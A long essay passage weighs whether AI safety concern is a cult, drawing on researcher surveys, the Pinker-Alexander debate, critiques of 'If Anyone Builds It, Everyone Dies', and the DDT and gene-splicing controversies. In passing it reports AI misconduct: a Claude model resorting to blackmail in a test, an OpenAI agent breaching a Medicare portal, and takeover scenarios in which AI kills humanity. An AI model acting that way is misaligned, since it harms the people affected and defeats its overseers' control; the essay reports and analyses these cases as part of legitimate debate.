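Some of the evidence of insularity comes from members. In a reply to *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a LessWrong essay by a Christian who would love the rationalists to embrace the gospel, a reader described the community as "a kind of sanctuary from the rest of the world". People can exchange ideas there without arguing over the foundations again. This saves time, as it does for physicists, but an outsider who doubts the foundations may get a tired answer or none.

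The membership is narrow too. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites the EA movement's own 2024 survey, in which about 70 percent of members leaned left, 69 percent were men, 75 percent were white and the average age was 32. These figures cover everyone who answered, including people who work on malaria or animal welfare rather than AI. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed AI researchers in general and found that 81 percent were men, so effective altruism is less male than AI research.

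The political skew probably matters more, because people with similar politics may have the same blind spots, for instance about how well regulators do their job. But the skew doesn't explain the fear of extinction, since many of the strongest critics of that fear are also on the left.

### Worry outside the movement

Concern about advanced AI is common among AI researchers, not limited to a sect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The survey result doesn't show how many of them fear extinction, since someone could want a slowdown because of fraud or lost jobs.

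Another series of surveys includes direct questions about extinction. AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, has run it four times since 2016. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the 2024 results, from 1,580 mostly academic researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

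Critics object to who asks the question and how. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about the 2023 round, argued that the framing favours alarming answers. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

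O'Donovan's team instead asked an open question in a survey in the summer of 2024. They invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent, and a further 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. On a separate question, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

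The two results are compatible, because a person can take one risk seriously and still worry more about another. Many AI researchers seem to give catastrophe a probability that would be alarming in any other industry, but few name it as their biggest concern. The AI Impacts figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that only a cult takes extinction seriously. The UCL figures show that the safety community's priorities are unusual among AI researchers, which is a fair objection to anyone who says that "the experts" share them. Both surveys probably over-represent people who care about the subject. Fewer than one in twelve of the people O'Donovan's team invited completed the questionnaire.

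### Disagreement inside it

Members of the safety community disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Duncan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above one in ten. Arnold thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. According to Alexander, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo says about 80 percent, while Eliezer Yudkowsky regards extinction as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence. This disagreement helps explain why some of them build advanced models and others want the work to stop.

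The premises vary as well. Brennan points out that effective altruists often accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism, so supporting one movement in the TESCREAL acronym doesn't mean supporting them all. Effective altruists also disagree about other causes. In Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, over a third of them rated climate change near the top, and a similar share thought it should get little or no money.

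### What counts as a religion

Whether AI safety is a religion depends on the definition. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. AI safety doesn't meet that definition, because the superintelligence its members fear would be a machine built by engineers. They may be wrong about it, but that would be a mistake about technology. Many of them are hostile to the supernatural. The LessWrong reader who praised the community as a sanctuary called the rejection of faith an unofficial test of full membership.

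The sociologist Émile Durkheim, who cared more about what religion does, defined it as beliefs and practices concerning sacred things that unite people in a moral community. Solstice qualifies quite easily by that definition. As Duncan observes, it gives people company, ceremony and a common story of where humanity fits in, and it lets them face their mortality together. The description then fits the few hundred people in the hall and others like them elsewhere, but not a computer scientist in Seoul who has published one paper on model safety and never heard of the event.

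How much the label discredits the warnings also depends on the definition. If researchers inferred the danger from revelation, that would be a good reason to ignore them, but they don't. Singing together about a danger they believe in on other grounds is not evidence against it, just as a vigil held by climate scientists for the glaciers would not be evidence against melting. A weaker worry is that people find it hard to abandon a belief when their friends, job and holidays depend on it. This concerns how researchers would respond to contrary evidence, so it matters whether such evidence is possible.

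### Can anything show the warnings to be wrong?

The most developed case that it isn't possible is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). All three are founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They complain that no single text or argument unifies the AI safety community, so they target *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Their complaint counts against describing AI safety as a creed.

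The book argues that current training methods give an AI preferences very different from human ones, and that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and nobody could have predicted from this that they would love ice cream.

Barnett and colleagues raise four main objections:

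1. The chapter that is supposed to establish the thesis offers stories in place of data, including a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens. An online appendix does list real incidents, such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a Grok model that called itself "MechaHitler". But blackmail and antisemitism are all too human, so these incidents are poor evidence of alien drives.
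2. Friendly behaviour never counts against the theory. When a chatbot is nice, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its training taught it to act that way, so its niceness reveals little about its real goals. By that reasoning, the three critics say, a co-worker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone.
3. Evolution is the wrong comparison. It can shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly. They think this resembles how a child learns from its culture, and a child raised to think lending at interest is wrong usually does think so.
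4. The book insists that humanity gets only one try. But AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which they are strong enough to cause trouble and too weak to take over, as Microsoft is today. Engineers can find and fix problems during that stage.

They conclude that the method is closer to theology than to science. They consider belief in a flat Earth false but not theological, because it starts from an observation. They say Yudkowsky and Soares build long chains of reasoning about ideal, immensely powerful beings that don't exist, and arrive at a doctrine about the end of the world.

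The cookie analogy overlooks that developers reward chatbots for being pleasant, whereas nobody has spent months rewarding the co-worker for baking. We would therefore expect a chatbot to be pleasant whether or not its goals are dangerous, so its pleasantness is only weak evidence for one theory over the other. The objection is still a good reason not to count every bad incident in the theory's favour while setting aside every good one. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer it by saying in advance what rate of misbehaviour, in what kind of test, would make them less worried.

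When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers defended the book. One argued that many of the relevant behaviours may not appear until AI systems are far more capable, so an argument from logic is legitimate. The same reader complained that sceptics dismiss dangerous behaviour as artificial when researchers do produce it in the laboratory. Another thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous enough. Others sided with the critics, including one who wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to rely more on evidence and said he was open to bets of up to $10,000 against the early arrival of transformative AI.

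The word "unfalsifiable" fits only some of the warnings, as those bets illustrate. The claim that a future superintelligence will kill everyone can't be tested until it is too late, but claims about the developments leading up to it can be tested sooner. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gave dates for a series of advances, which anyone can check against what happens. The forecasters should lose credibility if the advances don't arrive on time and gain it if they do, but only on the questions they answered.

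Opposing camps can also see the same event as confirmation of their views. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (September 2026) presented the breach as proof that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a "machine god" is making it worse. A safety researcher could equally present it as an early case of an AI doing what nobody wanted. Neither reading is strong evidence unless someone made the prediction beforehand.

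### Pinker's case and Alexander's replies

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made the other prominent case against the warnings. In a 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced, he accused people who worry about extinction of sharing a "bad epistemic habit" with the rationalist and EA communities. He wrote that they start from a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another.

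A long chain of premises weakens an argument. If an argument needs five independent premises and each is 80 percent likely, there is only a 33 percent chance that all five are true. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) roughly measured this problem by using language models to break down 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, all from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, into their premises. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average, only slightly more than the 5.47 for optimistic ones. How the premises fit together may matter more. Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control superintelligence permanently was a single nested chain, whereas Yann LeCun reached his reassuring conclusion by three separate routes, any of which might be enough.

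The same analysis gives some reason to doubt that the dispute is ideological. Of the disagreements underlying the split between optimists and pessimists about extinction, 40 percent were about what causes what, 26 percent were about forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but differ over how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The analysis covers only what guests said on one podcast, and people don't always give their real reasons.

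Pinker returned to the subject in November 2026, after the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, had challenged him to a public debate. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the AI 2027 scenario's darker ending, in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that the forecasters' single most likely year for the crucial advances was 2027, then about six weeks away, although their median dates were somewhat later. Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). A few days later, he discussed where the figures come from and whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power in an interview with Shermer, *AI Doomsday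 Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

The complaint about numbers is fair. Thoughtful people with the same information give figures between 10 percent and near-certainty, which suggests that the figures partly reflect temperament. But refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement, because a legislator who does nothing about a danger has in effect decided that it is small. Anyone can judge how far to trust a person's forecast of extinction, which can't itself be scored, by scoring that person's forecasts about other things.

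On that test, Pinker has done badly on AI's abilities. His central objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that grows without limit. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that still has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied in October that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the fact that each generation of models has been smarter than the last. In 2022 the two had argued over whether larger models would still fail at sums such as two trophies plus one, and Pinker guessed they would. By the time of Alexander's letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

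This record supports Alexander's view of how capable AI will become. It is much weaker support for his estimate of the odds of human extinction, which also depend on what goals capable AIs will have and whether people can correct them. The quarrel also has little bearing on safeguards. As Robbins notes, both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

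The charge that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does is partly a prediction about psychology, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then asked how worried participants were about each kind of danger.

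Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which suggests that attention is not a fixed quantity. In every condition, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that frightening ordinary people about extinction makes them care less about discrimination or misinformation. But a few headlines are much less exposure than years of coverage. The experiments also don't test how institutions divide limited resources. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes. To find out whether concern about extinction takes time and money from other problems, someone would have to examine committee calendars and grant budgets.

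### The origin of a claim and the truth of it

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor source for a chemical theory, but the theory was right, and chemists accepted it because it explained their results.

Both sides in the AI dispute accept in principle that a claim should be judged separately from the person making it. In September 2026 Alexander accused Pinker of promoting the ideas that people fear AI because they are male, and that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) replied that he had criticised claims and never Alexander himself, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". If Alexander's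 list is accurate, every item on it is an ad hominem fallacy, because a person's sex or lifestyle doesn't determine whether they are right about AI.

It is still reasonable to consider a speaker's motive when the speaker's word is the evidence. Most people can't examine an AI model themselves. When an expert tells them a model is dangerous, how much they learn depends on how likely the expert would be to say so even if it were safe.

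Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. A neutral expert would warn of the danger in 80 percent of cases where it is real and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 cases, the danger is real in 100 and not in 900, so the expert gives 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms. A warning from this expert therefore has a 47 percent chance of being correct (80 out of 170).

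If the speaker is a committed believer who would warn in 95 percent of real cases and 90 percent of false ones, the result is 95 correct warnings and 810 false alarms. About 10.5 percent of the 905 warnings are correct, so a warning barely changes the listener's initial estimate of 10 percent. The table adds two cases for an investor in AI, who would rather not alarm anyone.

| What the listener hears | How often, if the danger is real | How often, if it isn't | Listener's estimate, starting at 10% |
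|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral expert warns | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| A committed believer warns | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| An investor says there is no danger | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| An investor warns | 10% | 5% | 18% |

Even fully justified distrust only returns the listener to his original estimate of 10 percent. To go lower, he would have to think the believer is less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't, and hardly anyone thinks that about a fanatic. Hearing that AI safety is a cult is therefore no reason to conclude that AI is safe. If a 10 percent chance of danger was enough to justify a safeguard before the believer spoke, it is still enough afterward.

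Warnings from more believers add little. Ten believers judging independently would together raise the estimate only to about 16 percent, and members of a close community don't judge independently. A believer's decision not to warn would be far more informative, cutting the estimate in this example to about 5 percent. Safety researchers who say publicly which dangers they consider overblown therefore make their other warnings more credible.

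A researcher's ideology gives little reason to discount evidence that other people can check. If a safety researcher publishes the exact test in which a model resorted to blackmail, a sceptic can run it again, and the result won't depend on the researcher's affiliations. Motive can still influence which tests researchers run and which results they publish. Someone who tries a hundred scenarios and reports only the frightening one may describe it accurately and still mislead readers, so a sceptic should ask what other scenarios the researcher tried and what happened in them.

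### What a sacrifice can prove

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean what they said. Alexander reports that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Such people seem unlikely to be part of a marketing campaign.

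But the committed believer in the table is also sincere. People have died for religions that contradict each other, so at least some of them died for something false. A resignation might deserve more weight because the person worked inside the company and saw things outsiders haven't. In that case, listeners should ask what the person saw rather than how much they gave up by leaving.

Timing also helps test motive, because money can't explain a belief that someone held before there was money in it. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before the company existed and when he had no job in technology. Alexander cites the 62-page transcript as proof that the warnings aren't a corporate plot. It is good evidence of that, but it also records Amodei debating strategy with Yudkowsky and other AI safety enthusiasts, so a critic who attributes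 the warnings to a close-knit movement could cite it too.

### Critics with money in AI

The test applies equally to people who say the danger is small. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Barnett and colleagues would have to reconsider their business if Yudkowsky were right. By the reasoning in the table, their reassurance should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger, and neither should a believer's alarm.

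Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have done much to amplify the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign, and that they have their own motives. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise the risks, and that any powerful interest group deserves suspicion. If both are true, there is money behind both sides, and tracing it does not show whether the warnings about AI are true.

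Worried researchers have committed the fallacy too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, set out to classify sceptics "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" and to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Later in the paper, they say they can't in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. The second position is better. Whether training resembles evolution or a child's upbringing is a question about neural networks, and Mechanize's financial interests don't affect the answer.

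Company leaders' warnings about their own products are harder to assess. The 18 percent figure in the table is based on the assumption that a warning goes against the investor's interests. Anyone who thinks that talk of dangerous, all-powerful AI attracts customers, or brings in rules that keep competitors out, would expect those leaders to warn whether or not the danger was real, and should treat their warnings much like a believer's. Alexander thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Sales figures or share prices could help resolve the disagreement over whether fear helps or hurts an AI company's business.

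## Did such labels stop safeguards on pesticides and gene splicing?

The labels did not stop safeguards in either case. Chemical companies began calling Rachel Carson a fanatic after she warned about the insecticide DDT, and ten years later the United States banned most uses of it. Rules for gene splicing came only two years after the first widely publicised warning, although people on each side of that dispute accused the other of hysteria or self-interest. Both warnings were examples of precautionary science, in which researchers warn of a possible grave harm and call for restraint before the harm is certain. It is harder to tell whether the labels delayed or weakened the safeguards.

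### The attacks on Rachel Carson

Carson had a master's degree in zoology, had spent sixteen years as a government biologist and writer, and was famous for her books about the sea. In *Silent Spring*, Carson (1962) warned that farmers and officials were spreading enormous quantities of poison with little idea of what it did to soil, water, wildlife or people. Her main example was DDT, which had protected soldiers and civilians from typhus and malaria in the Second World War, but which lasts for years and builds up in animals' fat. She did not want to abolish insecticides. According to Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, friendly reviewers most often quoted the passage in which she said so and objected to putting potent chemicals "indiscriminately into the hands of persons largely or wholly ignorant" of the harm they could do.

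*The New Yorker* ran extracts from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in June 1962, three months before the book came out, so the pesticide industry had time to prepare. By July, opponents were calling her "a fanatic defender of the cult of the balance of nature", according to Bill Moyers Journal's *Rachel Carson*. Krupke, Prasad and Anelli (2007), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring*, attribute the phrase to the president of Montrose Chemical, the largest producer of DDT, and to Robert White-Stevens, an American Cyanamid executive who became the industry's chief spokesman. White-Stevens said that following Carson's "teachings" would return humanity to the Dark Ages.

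The industry's trade association spent more than $250,000 on its campaign and warned editors that favourable reviews could cost them advertising. Monsanto distributed 5,000 copies of "The Desolate Year", a parody of Carson's opening chapter in which a world without pesticides succumbs to famine and disease. The parody at least addressed consequences rather than Carson's character, but it attacked a total ban that she hadn't proposed.

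Some scientists also used such labels. Darby (1962), who chaired the biochemistry department at Vanderbilt University, predicted in *Silence, Miss Carson* that Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* would appeal to organic gardeners, opponents of fluoride, and "pseudo-scientists and faddists", and would aggravate the reader's "neurotic anxiety". He did not call Carson hysterical or a fanatic; *Time* called her case "hysterically overemphatic", according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist*. Darby also made objections that deserved an answer, saying that Carson confused the danger to workers who handle pesticides with the danger from residues on food, and that she hadn't produced one example of a person whom residues had harmed.

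But he told scientists that the book "should be ignored" largely because of who had written it. He contrasted Carson's qualifications with those of distinguished scientists who considered farm chemicals safe when used properly. He counted among them the president's science advisers and Emil Mrak, a university head who had led a similar inquiry for a state governor.

The most famous label has the weakest evidence behind it. Many accounts say that Ezra Taft Benson, a former secretary of agriculture, called Carson "probably a communist". The Environment & Society Portal places the remark in a private letter to former President Eisenhower, but it cites a page of Linda Lear's 1997 biography of Carson rather than the letter itself. Accounts also conflict over how publicly Benson spoke. The Portal places his question about why a "spinster" worried about genetics in the same letter, whereas Macmillan's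 *From Silent Spring To Noisy Summer* says he asked it in front of the press. If he wrote the communist remark only to Eisenhower, it can't have turned the public against her.

Some critics did question Carson's loyalty in other ways. A reader wrote to *The New Yorker* about her "Communist sympathies". Velsicol, which made two of the pesticides she criticised, suggested to her publisher that she might be part of a plot to reduce the West's food supply to Eastern bloc levels.

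Carson questioned motives too. She wrote that the chemical industry paid for the entire research programmes of some leading insect scientists, and asked how much anyone could trust their assurances. Krupke and colleagues, who are also entomologists, know of no study showing that entomologists slanted results to suit a sponsor. Carson's question was a fair reason to want evidence from researchers the industry did not fund, but it did not show that the chemicals were dangerous.

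### From a presidential review to a ban

In late summer 1962, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether the government would look into pesticides. According to The New York Review of Books, he replied that it already was, particularly since "Miss Carson's book". His Science Advisory Committee appointed a panel of nine, none of them from a pesticide company. The members included university biologists, the director of a state agricultural research station, an official of the Massachusetts Audubon Society and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

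*Use of Pesticides*, a report the President's Science Advisory Committee published in May 1963, praised pesticides for increasing harvests and controlling disease, and said their use must continue. It also cited volunteers who had swallowed up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day for months without apparent harm. But it found that regulators had set legal limits for residues of dieldrin, aldrin and some other chemicals without ever establishing a dose that had no effect on animals. Darby had assured his readers that such limits included "a very wide margin of safety".

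The panel wanted officials to be able to restrict a pesticide if there was "reasonable doubt" about its safety. Its goal was to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides. As a first step, it suggested that federal agencies restrict their own large-scale use of persistent insecticides, except where needed to control insects that carry disease. It also credited Carson, saying that people had generally been unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until her book. A writer in *Science* called the result "a fairly thorough-going vindication" of her thesis, but added that she had gone beyond the scientific evidence to shock.

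The government took nine more years to ban DDT. In 1969 a federal commission recommended ending its use within two years, except where it was essential to human health or welfare. The commission's chairman was Emil Mrak, so two of the authorities Darby had cited against Carson now supported restrictions. The Nixon administration set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, and in June 1972 the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled nearly all remaining uses, effective at the end of that year. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists exceptions for public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973) noted that DDT makers sued, arguing that the order was unwarranted, while environmentalists argued that it didn't go far enough.

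Other factors besides Carson's book contributed to the 1972 ban on DDT. The founders of the Environmental Defense Fund had gone to court in New York with evidence that unhatched osprey eggs contained high concentrations of DDT. Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* also points to an oil-well blowout off California, a river fire in Cleveland and the success of the first Earth Day in 1970. American use of DDT had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant, so the ban cost farmers much less than it would have a decade earlier. Carson's broader argument had less success. Mart reports that overall farm use of pesticides doubled by 1994.

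Later evidence supported the ban, more clearly for wildlife than for people. DDT makes some birds of prey lay eggs with shells so thin that they break. The lower 48 states had fewer than 500 pairs of bald eagles in 1963, and numbers had risen sharply by the ban's 25th anniversary, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*. Americans' dietary intake of DDT fell by about 86 percent between 1970 and 1973, based on figures in EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975). The ban was in force for only the last of those years, so earlier restrictions and falling use must explain some of the decline. Krupke and colleagues found no unequivocal evidence as of 2007 that DDT causes cancer in people. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed DDT as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

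### The malaria charge

By the 2000s Carson's opponents were accusing her of mass killing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much government regulation, ran a website that blamed her "false alarm" for the suffering of millions with malaria. In 2014 Breitbart News called her the 20th century's greatest female mass murderer, a charge that the Los Angeles Times' *Rachel Carson, 'mass murderer'?* (2017) describes as a myth. Hecht, in *How to make a villain*, argues that Carson's critics in the 1960s were defending modern science against what they saw as a threat, while the later ones were defending free markets and used her as a symbol of regulation in general, since every other rule would look worse if the most celebrated environmental rule turned out to have killed millions.

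The facts don't support the charge. Carson had not called for a ban on DDT, and she died in 1964, eight years before the United States imposed one. The ban exempted disease control and exports, so other countries could keep buying DDT to use against mosquitoes. Many still sprayed it inside houses decades later. Mosquitoes had also begun to develop resistance to DDT, a problem Carson had stressed.

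The journalist Tina Rosenberg made a milder claim in 2004 that is harder to dismiss. She praised Carson on several points but argued that DDT's reputation had become so bad that officials who knew how to use it safely didn't dare recommend it. The exemption in American law doesn't refute this argument, because a health ministry that depends on foreign donors may be unable to get money for DDT even where it is legal. Hecht notes that experts dispute how much DDT could now help against malaria. But if Rosenberg was right, a warning can do harm even when the resulting law contains a sensible exception.

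### The gene splicers' warning

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the work.

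In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave bacteria DNA from animal viruses. The signatories acknowledged the danger was only potential. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

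About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. These precautions included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and airlocks, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They judged some experiments too dangerous to attempt yet. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) records that an Academy committee approved the conclusions that May. The Academy was already involved, since Berg's group had written its letter as an Academy committee.

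NIH issued its guidelines on gene splicing on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and prohibited some experiments, but applied only to researchers with NIH funding. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend such rules to everyone, including companies, and passed none.

Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, thought the safeguards were too weak. He too used a religious comparison, likening Asilomar to a church council at which molecular bishops condemned heresies of their own making. He also said that the arsonists had formed their own fire brigade. Watson came to dismiss opponents of the research as kooks and incompetents. Critics thus accused the researchers of self-interest, and defenders of the research accused the critics of irrationality, much as in the dispute over AI.

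The quarrel became public in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the second-highest level of containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a hearing on the day the NIH guidelines came out, and spoke of Frankenstein's monster. Two Harvard biologists, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, opposed the laboratory, while several of their colleagues defended it. Vellucci's question about safety was reasonable, though his motives were easy to challenge because he had feuded with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park.

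The city council halted the riskier experiments in July, and the city appointed a board of residents to study them, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer. The board listened to scientists on both sides for months, and in January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead with a few precautions beyond those NIH required. The council made the recommendation law in February.

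By then evidence was coming in that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared. Researchers found that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* had great difficulty establishing itself in the human gut. At NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested something close to the worst case by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened its rules at the end of 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little special containment.

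Watson had by then changed his mind. In 1978 he published "Trying to Bury Asilomar", and he said publicly that he regretted signing the 1974 letter because it had raised an alarm about a danger for which nobody had evidence. His regret deserves some weight, since he had sat on the panel that supported Carson's main point and did not oppose precaution in general. But when he signed the letter, nobody had run the experiments that later reassured him. His complaint is therefore stronger against the rules that NIH kept after the first reassuring results than against the pause itself.

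### What may have protected the safeguards

The most plausible protection against such labels is review by a body outside the dispute. An official who thought Carson a fanatic could ignore her and still accept the panel's findings, because its members had no record of campaigning against DDT and said much in favor of pesticides. In the earlier table's terms, the official could class Carson as a committed believer and the panel as neutral experts. Darby had also told his readers to trust those advisers, which made the findings awkward for his side to reject.

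The Cambridge board, by contrast, cleared research that a mayor had tried to stop. A resident who suspected Harvard's scientists of caring only about their careers could now rely on the judgment of a nurse and an engineer with nothing to gain. A reviewer can offer this assurance only if it could have decided either way, and the same is true of the outside evaluators of AI companies.

Outside review is only a partial explanation. Audubon's *Rachel Carson and JFK, an Environmental Tag Team* describes how Kennedy's administration defended Carson against the chemical industry, so his panel wasn't wholly detached from politics. A less sympathetic president might never have asked for a review, or might have suppressed it. The panel's findings also didn't settle the matter quickly, and official reviews haven't spared climate scientists from similar attacks.

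A second possible protection is a warning from inside the profession. Critics could hardly call Berg and his colleagues ignorant of molecular biology or hostile to it, and delaying their own experiments made their concern more credible. Carson was easier to dismiss as an amateur. This might explain why gene splicing got its rules in two years and DDT took ten. Another possible reason is that manufacturers, farmers and a government department supported DDT, whereas in 1974 only a small number of laboratories did gene splicing, and many of them depended on one funder.

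Credentials may also have mattered less than the size of Carson's audience. Robert Rudd reached the same conclusions as Carson in a 1964 book for scientists. Two years later, an ecologist observed that her opponents had largely ignored him. They couldn't fault his professional standing, but he was also much less of a threat because few members of the public would read him.

The third possible explanation is that officials could loosen the rules. Someone who thinks a warning is exaggerated has less to lose by accepting a restriction if it will end when the evidence turns out well. NIH could revise its guidelines without going back to Congress, and researchers had a strong incentive to run the tests that might free them from the rules. The DDT order was more permanent, but it followed lengthy hearings and still allowed public health uses. A flexible rule also lets people who would benefit from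 weakening it press for changes before the evidence is in. That doesn't seem to have caused serious harm with gene splicing, though nobody knew in advance that it wouldn't.

The attacks on Carson may also have failed simply because they persuaded few people who were not already against her. Mart finds the press coverage overwhelmingly positive, though Krupke and colleagues list hostile reviews in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, which all had large readerships. The label evidently worked on some people. In a speech that winter, Carson quoted a newspaper's report on the farm offices of two Pennsylvania counties, where nobody had read the book but "all disapproved of it heartily".

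The Entomological Society of America surveyed the public in 1962 and 1963 and concluded that the controversy had made no statistical difference to opinion on insecticides or the need for insect control. The Society had an interest in that result. If it was right, neither Carson nor her critics changed the average American's mind much, and advisers, judges and officials made the decisions that mattered. The chemical industry gained little from its hostility. According to Distillations, Robert Roland, who later led the industry's trade association, said it had been a mistake not to engage properly with Carson.

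Two successes are not enough to show which of these explanations is right. Both cases had some form of review and some flexibility in the rules, so historians cannot separate the effects of the two features. Nor can they know whether the ban would have come earlier or covered more chemicals if no one had used the word "fanatic." DDT left dead birds and measurable residues, which made Carson's warning easier to check than a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Testing whether independent review protects a safeguard would also require cases where reviewers backed a warning and governments still did little.

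## Did such labels weaken the warnings about nuclear winter and climate change?

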